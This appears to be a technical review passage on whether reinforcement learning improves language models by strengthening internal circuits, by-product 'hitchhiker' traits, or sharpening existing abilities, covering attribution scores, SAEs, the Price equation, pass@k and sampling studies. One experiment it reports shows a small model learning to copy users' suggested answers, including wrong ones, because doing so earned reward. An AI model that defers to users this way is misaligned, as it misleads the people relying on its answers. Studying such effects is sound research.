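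But the same process can later reduce variety. Once the new method's share reaches 99%, the old methods appear in only 8% of groups of eight. Hu and colleagues summarize several studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed the range of a model's answers while SFT widened it. They also describe a circuit analysis (Park and colleagues, 2025) in which SFT and distillation activated a set of new attention heads, while GRPO activated far fewer. The exploration argument predicts the opposite of these results. Keeping the argument would require assuming that the more varied answers early in training have a lasting effect inside the model.

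Sampling also adds no information by itself, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out. In RLVR, the information about which answers are right comes from the checker, and sampling determines which answers are checked. Sampling could still be valuable, but the formula describes changes to parameters and does not connect sampling to edge scores. New answers could in principle raise intensity, lower it or leave it unchanged. The idea that varied answers strengthen pathways is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

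Zhang and colleagues did not test the prediction for SFT, because all four of their "before" models had already gone through it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) provides some evidence from short-answer tasks, where SFT concentrated the edge scores according to Zhang and colleagues' entropy and kurtosis measures. The effective number of edges sharing the total score fell to 0.76 of its initial value in 23 of 32 test cases. This is the opposite of the pattern after online training, as the exploration argument would suggest. But the study's results for GRPO and DPO were inconclusive, so it does not show how the methods differ on the same tasks.

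### What the DPO pair rules out

If better performance required higher intensity, the Qwen2.5 pair should not have improved. Zhang and colleagues tested all four pairs on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows accuracy before and after the final training stage on the three datasets for which they also scored edges. The change in intensity at the longest cut is in brackets.

| Pair and final stage | MATH | GSM8K | College Math | Mean gain over seven benchmarks |
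|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 46.2 → 52.6 (+7%) | 82.1 → 87.9 (+13%) | 30.8 → 33.5 (+2%) | 4.9 points |
| Mistral, PPO | 29.1 → 32.6 (+13%) | 78.2 → 84.2 (+20%) | 17.5 → 19.9 (+16%) | 2.2 points |
| Distilled-Qwen, GRPO | 88.4 → 95.4 (+24%) | 90.3 → 93.4 (+15%) | 40.0 → 44.6 (+12%) | 10.6 points |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 75.7 → 82.6 (−4%) | 92.2 → 92.0 (−1%) | 41.9 → 42.5 (−5%) | 5.5 points |

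On MATH, the DPO pair gained 6.9 points and DeepSeek-Math gained 6.4. DPO also removed 28% of the remaining errors, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-Math. A model can therefore improve substantially without a rise in intensity.

The DPO result rules out only the claim that every gain from this kind of training requires higher intensity. Online training may still work differently from DPO. GRPO could have improved DeepSeek-Math by strengthening its connections, while DPO improved Qwen2.5 in some other way.

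If stronger connections drove the gains in the online pairs, larger rises in intensity should accompany larger gains in accuracy. Across the nine online entries in the table, the correlation is only about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance with nine values from three models. Intensity rose more in Mistral than in DeepSeek-Math on all three datasets, but Mistral's mean accuracy gain was less than half as large. However, a percentage point isn't equally hard to gain at 30% and at 90% accuracy, so these comparisons are weak evidence either for or against the view.

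The contrast between DPO and the online methods is also weaker than it seems. According to the model card for RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, training ran in rounds. In each round, the developers sampled several answers from the most recently trained model, ranked them with a rule-based reward, and trained on the resulting preference pairs with the DPO loss. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), a separate group who developed this recipe, paired the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one. The answers therefore did not all come from the starting model, contrary to what the explanation based on a fixed data source assumes.

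If the model learned from new answers of its own, new answers alone were not enough to raise intensity. The model may need new answers at every step rather than once per round. The cause could also be the DPO loss or the model itself. The Qwen2.5 pair started from a different base model than DeepSeek-Math and trained on different problems, so its intensity might not have risen under GRPO either.

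RLHFlow has released models that would allow a better comparison, but Zhang and colleagues did not include them. The group trained two models from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one with PPO and the other with iterative DPO, both without SFT first. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the base model scored 52.4%, the PPO model 79.4% and the DPO model 76.8%. Edge scores from these three models would show whether intensity still rises only under PPO when the starting point is the same and the gains are similar.

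Comparisons of published models can also mislead when a model's training combined several methods. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measured how unequally attribution scores are distributed over a model's internal features. A light GRPO run did not change this inequality. The inequality was higher in Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model than in its base model, but the instruction-tuned model had gone through SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation, so the difference cannot be credited to any one of them.

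*Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared four models trained with reinforcement learning with their common base model in three domains. Intensity rose and kurtosis fell in all 12 comparisons, which makes it less likely that the pattern Zhang and colleagues found is peculiar to their models. Information complexity, however, did not follow performance. One GRPO model outperformed the base in every domain, but its complexity on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, fell from 0.255 to 0.020.

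Kurtosis therefore holds up best in these tests, since it fell in the DPO pair as well as in nearly all the online comparisons. A defender of the causal view would do better to argue that training helps by spreading the work over more connections than by making connections stronger. But that would weaken the case that online training is special. Kurtosis also fell by 14% in the DPO pair on GSM8K, where accuracy did not improve, although a model that already scores 92% has little room to improve.

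### SFT and reinforcement learning from one base model

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and GRPO versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, all trained on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Because both versions of each model share a starting point, the comparison is easier to interpret. GRPO beat SFT on every mathematics benchmark, and the differences were sometimes much larger outside mathematics. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the Qwen3 base model scored 78.5%, the SFT version 51.8% and the GRPO version 89.5%.

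To compare the models internally, Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity of several models with one list of features. For each token, the crosscoder reads the residual stream at the middle layer of both models and computes an activation for each feature, most of them zero. It then reconstructs each model's residual stream from the same activations $f$, using a different set of vectors $W^{(i)}$ for each model $i$:

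$$\hat{a}^{(i)} = W^{(i)} f + b^{(i)}$$

The length of a feature's vector in each model indicates how strongly the feature appears there. Shi and colleagues divide the length in the trained model by the sum of the lengths in both models. A feature with length 3 in the trained model and 1 in the other gets a value of 0.75, a feature that both models share equally gets 0.5, and one that exists only in the trained model gets 1.

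Most features had values near 0.5 under both methods. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and others near 0, meaning it introduced new features and dropped old ones. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. A single crosscoder for all three models showed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changes the weight of features that the base model already has.

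This fits the idea that training strengthens existing circuits. It fits less well with the claim that online training brings a wider range of pathways into use than SFT does, although training could change features in one layer differently from edges between layers.

The comparison is also less controlled than "identical data" suggests. Both methods used the same problems, but SFT learned from complete solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while GRPO learned from the base model's own attempts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT. Some of the greater internal change after SFT may therefore come from these differences rather than from using imitation instead of reward.

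Shi and colleagues then intervened on features directly. For each of five multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the GRPO model than in the base model at the last token of these questions, and kept those that stood out on all five benchmarks. This left 50 features for Qwen3 and 16 for Qwen2.5.

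Setting these features to zero in the GRPO models caused between 14% and 46% of the answers to become wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. Setting the same features to a high fixed value in the base models caused between 12.5% and 56% of the answers to become right. The effects also appeared on two benchmarks that were not used to choose the features. Testing the driver hypothesis requires both kinds of intervention, and both changed accuracy in the direction it predicts.

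The question selection makes the results look stronger than they are, though. The base model starts with 0% correct on these questions and the GRPO model with 100%, so any disturbance that changes answers can only raise the base model's score and lower the GRPO model's. Random choice among four options would get 25% right. On LogiQA, one of the two additional benchmarks, which has four options per question, the base models gained 23.3% and 24.0%. On the other, PIQA, which has two, the gains of 28.2% and 32.9% fall short of the 50% that random choice would give. The gains on SciQ, 38.0% and 55.6%, are well above chance and harder to dismiss.

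Shi and colleagues do not report a control that amplifies an equal number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the gain is specific to the selected ones. They also do not report how many questions the base models stopped answering correctly. This matters because an intervention that corrected the answers to half of the selected questions but caused as many new errors on others would not have improved the model.

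Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may not be gains in reasoning. Qwen3's base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance for five-option questions, and GRPO raised this to 50.5%. Qwen2.5's base model already scored 77.6%, and GRPO left it at 76.1%. Qwen3's gain may come partly from learning to apply knowledge it already had to multiple-choice questions.

Shi and colleagues infer from the amplification results that the base model has the necessary knowledge and circuitry but does not normally activate it. Dormant circuits could explain this, but so could a model learning when to use abilities it already has. The interventions are some evidence that internal changes from reinforcement learning affect performance. They do not test whether intensity or diversity is responsible, because Shi and colleagues changed a few dozen features at most and did not measure edge scores.

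## The case that the internal changes are by-products

Selection for one property often changes others. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails, none of which makes a fox tame. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, argue that reinforcement learning affects language models in a similar way, and they call properties that spread like this hitchhiker traits. If larger edge scores are hitchhiker traits, they could appear after every successful training run without explaining any of the gain.

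### The Price equation

Consider all the pairs of a question and an answer that a model might produce. Let $P_t$ be the probability of a pair after $t$ updates, $s_t$ the amount of some trait in that pair, and $T_t$ the average of the trait over all pairs. The trait can be a property of the text, such as its length, or of the model's internal state while it processes the text. The next update multiplies the probability of each pair by a ratio $\omega = P_{t+1}/P_t$. These ratios average exactly 1 under the old probabilities, because the new probabilities must still add up to 1. With $E$ for an average under the old probabilities and $\Delta s$ for the change in a pair's own score, the change in the trait is

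$$\Delta T = E[\omega\,(s_t + \Delta s)] - E[s_t] = \big(E[\omega s_t] - E[\omega]E[s_t]\big) + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The second step only inserts $E[\omega]$, which equals 1. The expression in the large brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{E[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In a language model, the selection term is the part of the change that comes from the model producing some answers more often and others less often. The transmission term is the part that comes from the same answer now having a different score.

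Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, and the first two set out their working as a numbered list. The trait scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.50. An update multiplies the probabilities by 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, which makes them 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The model now writes a numbered list with probability 0.65. The covariance gives the same increase:

$$\text{Cov}(\omega, s) = \frac{1.4 + 1.2 + 0 + 0}{4} - 1 \times 0.50 = 0.15$$

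The checker may have rewarded the first two answers only because their results were right. If the lists had appeared in the first and last answers instead, the trait would have stayed at 0.50, because 1.4 and 0.6 average 1. A trait can spread without affecting the reward if it tends to occur in the answers that training makes more likely.

Transmission is zero for a property of the text, since a numbered list remains a numbered list whichever version of the model processes it, but an internal score can change when the model is updated. Suppose the trait were the activity of some internal unit, and the update also lowered its score on the first two answers from 1 to 0.8. Transmission would then be $0.65 \times (-0.2) = -0.13$. The average would rise only from 0.50 to 0.52, although each of the two effects is more than six times as large as this net change.

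### A trait that cannot help

Soubki and colleagues first constructed a case in which the trait has no influence on the reward. Their policy is a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, which makes 8,192 pairs. Every pair has a hidden quality $z$, drawn from a normal distribution, and the chance of a reward depends only on $z$. The pair also has the trait if

$$\mu + \gamma z + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;\xi > 0$$

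where $\xi$ is random noise, $\mu$ determines how common the trait is, and $\gamma$ determines how closely it goes with quality. Anyone could remove the trait from all 8,192 pairs without affecting the reward.

The policy started with equal probabilities and was trained for 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait became more common when $\gamma$ was positive and less common when it was negative, but expected reward followed the same course in every setting. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and half of all pairs have the trait, a policy that always chose the best of the 16 actions would show the trait on about 83% of prompts.

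In this toy case, the researchers could reverse the sign of $\gamma$ and the reward would rise just as fast while the trait declined, so the trait is clearly irrelevant to the gain. Nobody can reverse the correlations between a real model's habits and its correct answers in this way, because they come from its earlier training.

Reinforcement learning also has side effects that clearly do not help with the trained task. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models more prone to tool hallucination, which means calling tools that do not exist or do not suit the task. This happened even when the models were trained on mathematics problems that involve no tools. The sampled answers contained no bad tool calls, so training could not have rewarded them. The side effect presumably spread because a model uses the same parameters for mathematics and for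 tools. By-products can therefore arise even when the trait is not correlated with reward on the training problems.

### Internal features below the trained layers

For their main experiment on internal traits, Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that describes a model's internal state at one layer as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. It resembles the crosscoder that Shi and colleagues used, but describes only one model. Their SAE reads layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which has two billion parameters and 24 layers, numbered from 0. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which at most 100 are active at any token. An answer's score on a feature is that feature's highest activation on any of the answer's tokens.

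Before training, the researchers sampled answers to GSM8K problems and chose 15 features. Five had the strongest positive correlations with correctness (about 0.25 to 0.27), five had the strongest negative ones (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five had almost no correlation. The researchers then trained the model with 20 GRPO updates on GSM8K, changing only layers 13 to 23. Layer 12 receives no input from later layers, so a given text produces the same features there before and after training. Transmission is therefore zero, and a feature's average can change only if the model writes different answers.

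On average, features that correlated positively with correctness generally became more active and those that correlated negatively became less active, while the other five stayed fairly close to their starting levels. After each update, the researchers estimated the covariance from 512 answers by the old model, using the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. They compared this estimate with the change they measured on fresh answers from both models. For the ten features that correlated with correctness, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 across three training runs, with a slope of 1.02.

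This close agreement does not test a theory of why accuracy rises, because the Price equation is an identity and holds for every update, whatever the reason for the learning. The correlation of 0.98 confirms that the researchers can estimate the equation's terms accurately from 512 answers. The calculation also requires the updated model's probabilities, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as a form of accounting, not a way to forecast training.

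All the features levelled off after about three to five updates, but the share of correct answers in the training batches kept growing. It averaged 16.3% over the first three batches and 62.9% over the last three. Increases in these features therefore cannot explain the later gains. They could still have contributed to the early gains or been necessary for the later ones. The feature scores may also miss later changes, because a maximum over tokens does not show whether a feature becomes active more often within an answer.

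The grading method may explain such a rapid early change. The prompt contained four worked examples, each ending with the word "Answer" and a number, and the grader used the last such number in the model's output. Base models often continue a pattern like this by inventing and answering another question, and the grader would then read the wrong number. A model could score much higher just by learning to stop after its first answer. A feature that responds to the start of a new question would then correlate negatively with correctness and almost disappear within a few updates, without having any role in the arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues did not identify what their features represent, so this is a guess.

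### Changed text and changed computation

In this experiment, average activity at layer 12 changed even though training had not changed that layer or any layer before it. The same could happen in any comparison where each model processes its own text, as in the measurements by Zhang and colleagues.

A small change in processing can have a large effect on the text a model writes. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measures how much next-token probabilities differ between models trained with reinforcement learning and their base models when both are given the same preceding tokens. The differences were largest at the opening of the answer, whether the trained models or the base models had written the text. A different opening then changes the model's input for the rest of the answer.

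For example, suppose a feature has an average activation of 0.2 in answers that open in a conversational style and 0.6 in answers that open with a plan. If training raises the share of answers that open with a plan from 10% to 70%, the overall average doubles from 0.24 to 0.48, even if the model processes each kind of answer exactly as before.

Researchers can isolate the contribution of the text by having a single model read both sets of answers, because any systematic difference in its activations must then come from the text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes one such method, in which Llama 3.3 70B reads the answers and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) records how often each feature is active.

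The opposite approach is to hold the text constant and compare the models. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and recorded its features at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so every saved version of the model had the same input. The largest change in any feature's average was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer. Elsewhere, the paper reports much larger changes for individual features at layer 27, so the comparison between layers may be more reliable than the absolute sizes. If processing changes mainly in the late layers of other models too, a large early-layer difference between models that read their own text would more likely come from the text. However, the end of the question is only one position, and processing could change more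 in the middle of a solution.

Soubki and colleagues measured both effects together in a second set of runs, which differed from the first only in that training could change all 24 layers. To separate the effects over the first three updates, they calculated three averages for each feature:

1. the original model's score on its own answers
2. the original model's score on the trained model's answers
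3. the trained model's score on its own answers

The new text accounts for the difference between the first two averages, and the new processing accounts for the difference between the last two. For feature 27505 in the first run, the new text raised the average by 0.097 and the new processing lowered it by 0.143, for a net fall of 0.046. The other two runs showed the same pattern. Comparing only the first and third averages would suggest that training made the feature less active, but would not reveal that the trained model writes text that activates it more.

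The balance between the two effects varied widely between features. Over all of training, the average size of the transmission effect was 55% of the average observed change for the five features that had correlated positively with correctness, but only 2% for the five that had correlated negatively. An overall estimate for a model could therefore be badly wrong for a particular feature.

The researchers made these direct measurements because their covariance estimates for the first three updates combined were imprecise. Some answers had become so much more probable than others that the 512 samples were only as informative as about 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The direct measurements confirmed the signs for feature 27505, but they changed the estimated selection effect for one control feature in the third run from +0.009 to −0.042.

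### Drivers spread in the same way

In the example with four answers, the covariance is 0.15 whether or not the numbered lists helped. Writing a list might have helped make the first two answers correct by preventing the model from skipping a step, or the model might happen to use lists for the methods it knows best. The trait scores and probability ratios are the same in both cases, so the Price equation cannot be used to tell whether a trait is a driver or a by-product.

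The term "hitchhiker" does not make this distinction either. Soubki and colleagues apply it to any trait that the reward does not explicitly target but that changes because the model's probabilities shift between answers. Careful reasoning and frequent use of bullet points both meet this definition when the checker scores only the final number.

One of the researchers' own experiments probably produced an internal change that was a by-product of training but also a cause of the model's behavior. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the model received a reward only for choosing the correct option. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right across runs, then tested the models on questions where it was always wrong. Models trained with suggestions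 that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion, while those trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time were almost unaffected.

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying the suggestion beats guessing if the suggestion is right half the time, gains nothing at 25% and does worse at 10%. The copying habit spread in the conditions where it could earn rewards. The habit was undesirable and training did not target it, but it very likely helped the model earn more reward during training.

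The bird example that Soubki and colleagues use has a similar problem. They present the long tail of the male long-tailed widowbird as a trait that accompanies evolutionary fitness without causing it. In the 1982 experiment they cite, however, Malte Andersson cut feathers from some males and glued them onto others, and the males with lengthened tails had more success in mating. Tail length therefore does cause at least that part of a male's reproductive success. Andersson could establish this because he changed the tails himself. Observing that males with longer tails had more mates would have left both explanations open.

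A feature that correlates with reward during training may not improve accuracy. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, a feature that responds to paragraph breaks had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the reward. The breaks may help the model to work in steps, or they may be a habit with no effect on accuracy. Du and colleagues also removed features from the trained model. Removing one set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Removing a set that they had linked to arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, although their grading for this test ignored the format of the answer. These removals showed that some features contribute to correct answers and others hardly do, which the correlations could not show.

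An internal change that comes entirely from changes in the text can also help cause the gain. A model reads its own earlier tokens as it continues an answer. If training makes it more likely to write down an intermediate result, layer 12 will represent that result at later tokens, and later layers may use it to reach the solution. The corresponding feature's average would rise only because the model writes down such results more often, but the feature would still help produce the correct answer. In the experiment with the frozen layers, the activity at layer 12 may therefore have contributed to the gain even though layer 12 had not changed.

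### From features to edge scores

The toy policy shows that a trait can rise with the reward without contributing to it, and the experiment at layer 12 shows that internal averages can change because the text changes. Neither result establishes that the changes Zhang and colleagues reported are by-products. Soubki and colleagues followed 15 features in a small model for 20 updates and calculated no EAP scores.

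EAP scores also respond to training differently from features, because the gradient they use passes backwards through all the later layers. If training changes only layers 13 to 23, the outputs of earlier components on a given text stay the same, but the gradients that reach them can change. The score of an edge between layers 3 and 5 could therefore rise even though neither layer has changed. Freezing the early layers would not eliminate the transmission term for edge scores, and a higher score does not show where the model changed.

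The method with three averages would still work for intensity. It lacks only the earlier model's score on the later model's answers, which the crossed design would provide. If that score were 5.90×10⁻⁴ for DeepSeek-Math on MATH, for example, the new text would account for 0.26×10⁻⁴ of the rise in intensity and the new processing for 0.12×10⁻⁴. This split would not establish whether either part of the rise improved the answers.

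Anyone who considers the internal changes by-products must also explain what produces the gain. When training changed only layers 13 to 23, the share of correct answers in the training batches nearly quadrupled. When training could change all 24 layers, that share ended about seven points higher, at 69.8%. Changes in the upper layers were therefore enough for most of the improvement, but Soubki and colleagues did not examine what those layers had learned to do.

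## The case that training mainly changes which existing abilities are used

The upper layers might have learned to choose better among computations the model could already perform. Training would then raise accuracy by sharpening, meaning that the model would more often use computations that already led to correct answers, without any of the circuits that perform them becoming stronger.

The change needed to make a model use an ability it already has can be very small. Suppose that at some point in an answer the logit for "So" is 2, the logit for "Wait" is 1, and no other token is likely. The model writes "So" 73% of the time and goes on to reach a wrong result. When it writes "Wait", it checks its work. If training raises the logit for "Wait" by 2, the two percentages swap, and the model does in most answers a check it could already do before training. If a few dozen shifts like this produce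 the gain, explaining it doesn't require a broad strengthening of circuits.

Most of the evidence comes from the text that models produce. Researchers have also steered base models towards reasoning by intervening on their internals, and have obtained gains by training models with false rewards. The section "Experiments that transplant or remove what training changed" covers both.

### Giving the starting model more attempts

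Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model trained with reinforcement learning can solve and its starting model can't. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from both and compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models generally overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

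They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested saved versions along the way.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
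| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and that it reaches fewer of them as training goes on. The table supports the first claim well. The second is less straightforward, because most of the gain on the test problems came before most of the narrowing. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose by 14.9 points while pass@256 fell by only 0.8. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose by only 3.2 points, compared with 16.4 on the training problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by another 4.4. By then the model was probably overfitting to its 2,000 training problems, so the narrowing may have more to do with overfitting than with whatever produced the gain.

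Pass@k at large k is also a very generous standard for what a model "can" do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but lucky answers are still a concern, so Yue and colleagues checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 problems that the starting model rarely solved had at least one valid solution. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, five out of six did, not counting one ambiguous case.

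Their reading may have been lenient. They print two answers as examples of correct reasoning by the starting model, but one of them, about 900 residents who own various items, contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. It then subtracts one total from the other, so the errors cancel and the final answer of 73 is correct.

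A further check used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the starting model, about as low as the more probable of the starting model's own answers. This check covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the few that matter. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.1%, the perplexity rises only to 1.19, although the starting model would almost never produce all ten in one answer.

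Pass@k has detected new abilities in at least one case. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above the original at every number of attempts. The lack of a similar lead after reinforcement learning is therefore some evidence that it did not add new abilities, at least for the open models in this study, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters.

### Getting the gain without training

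If training only sharpens what a model already does, a better way of sampling from the untrained model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. Where $p(x)$ is the starting model's probability for a complete answer $x$, they sample answers in proportion to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

Power sampling favours answers that are probable as a whole, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with step A 40% of the time and always finishes in the same way. It begins with step B 60% of the time and then picks one of three finishes, so that each complete answer has a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the weights are $0.4^4$ for A and $0.6^4$ for B, and the model chooses A 16% of the time. Under power sampling with an exponent of 4, the weights are $0.4^4$ for A and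 three times $0.2^4$ for B, and the model chooses A 84% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a first step with one very likely continuation over a first step with several less likely ones.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, because they depend on every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old version or the new one according to a rule that favours the more probable text. It does this ten times before the model writes the next block. The procedure uses no checker. On MATH-500, it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

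The table gives accuracy in percent. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and GRPO used only mathematics problems for training.

| Starting model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
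| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, power sampling closes 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone closes 67% of it, so changing one setting recovers most of the apparent gain from training. Qwen2.5-7B scores 34.5% on the same test in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, which used a different set-up, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers run the starting model. The results for Phi-3.5-mini provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because that GRPO run barely improved the model in mathematics and made it worse at programming.

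Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from Zhang, Hao and colleagues, got a different result from a harder test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They ran the same sampler with an 8,192-token limit on three starting models and compared each with its GRPO version, using a temperature of 0.6 as the baseline. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO raised it to 84.4%. Across the three models, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of GRPO's gain. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it had no consistent advantage over ordinary sampling or always taking the most probable token, and GRPO scored far higher.

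The stronger baseline explains only part of this discrepancy. Karan and Du still recovered 61% and 70% of the gain for the two Qwen models when the gain is measured from their low-temperature results. The sampler may also work badly on long answers. In the AIME runs, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled. Repetitive text is very probable under most language models, so a method that looks for probable text can get stuck in it.

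Where the sampler cuts the text may matter too. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results from rewriting where the model is most uncertain about the next token. But when Zhang, Lu and colleagues rewrote only where they predicted that GRPO would have changed the model most, accuracy on 120 AIME problems stayed at the starting model's level. On hard problems, then, reinforcement learning seems to do something other than favour answers that were already probable under the starting model.

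### Swapping tokens between the two models

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO and the other with DAPO. They compared the models' next-token probabilities at every position in the trained models' answers. The probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

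They then tested whether the remaining positions matter. In the forward direction, the starting model generates the answer, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the two models' probabilities differ by more than a threshold. The reverse direction switches the models' roles. The counts below exclude swaps where both models would have generated the same token.

| Trained model | Test | Main writer | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy (%) |
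|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | Starting model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 |
| | | Trained model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | Starting model | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 → over 14 |
| | | Trained model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 → under 4 |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | Starting model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 |
| | | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
| | AIME 2025 | Starting model | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0 → over 33 |
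| | | Trained model | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0 → under 4.5 |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and the first few swaps already had a measurable effect. The forward results are more convincing because it's hard to triple accuracy by accident. In the reverse direction, SimpleRL's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell below 4% with 31 tokens from the starting model, which is lower than the starting model's own score. Some of the drop may come from switching between two models mid-solution.

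Training mostly promoted tokens that the starting model already ranked highly. At positions where the two models clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the starting model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the starting model. Meng and colleagues add that these rare promotions may still be important, since the stronger DAPO model makes more of them. A long series of individually plausible choices can also be very improbable as a whole. If the starting model would make each of 38 choices with a probability of 30%, it would make all of them about once in $10^{20}$ answers, though it presumably doesn't need every one to solve a problem.

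Using the finding in training gave inconclusive results. Average accuracy on three tests rose by 2.6 points when training gave more weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most, but it also rose by 2.4 points when training gave more weight to those whose probabilities were changing least.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran a simpler swap with better controls. They generated text with Qwen3-4B-Base as usual, but took the GRPO version's token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. About 4% of the tokens came from the GRPO version. On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the GRPO version alone.

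All of these answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Making the starting model begin with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. This is good evidence that training changed which abilities the model uses, since the word itself contains no mathematics. Using the starting model's own most probable token at the later points where the two models differed brought accuracy to only 14.7%, so the rest of the improvement depended on the tokens that the trained model selected.

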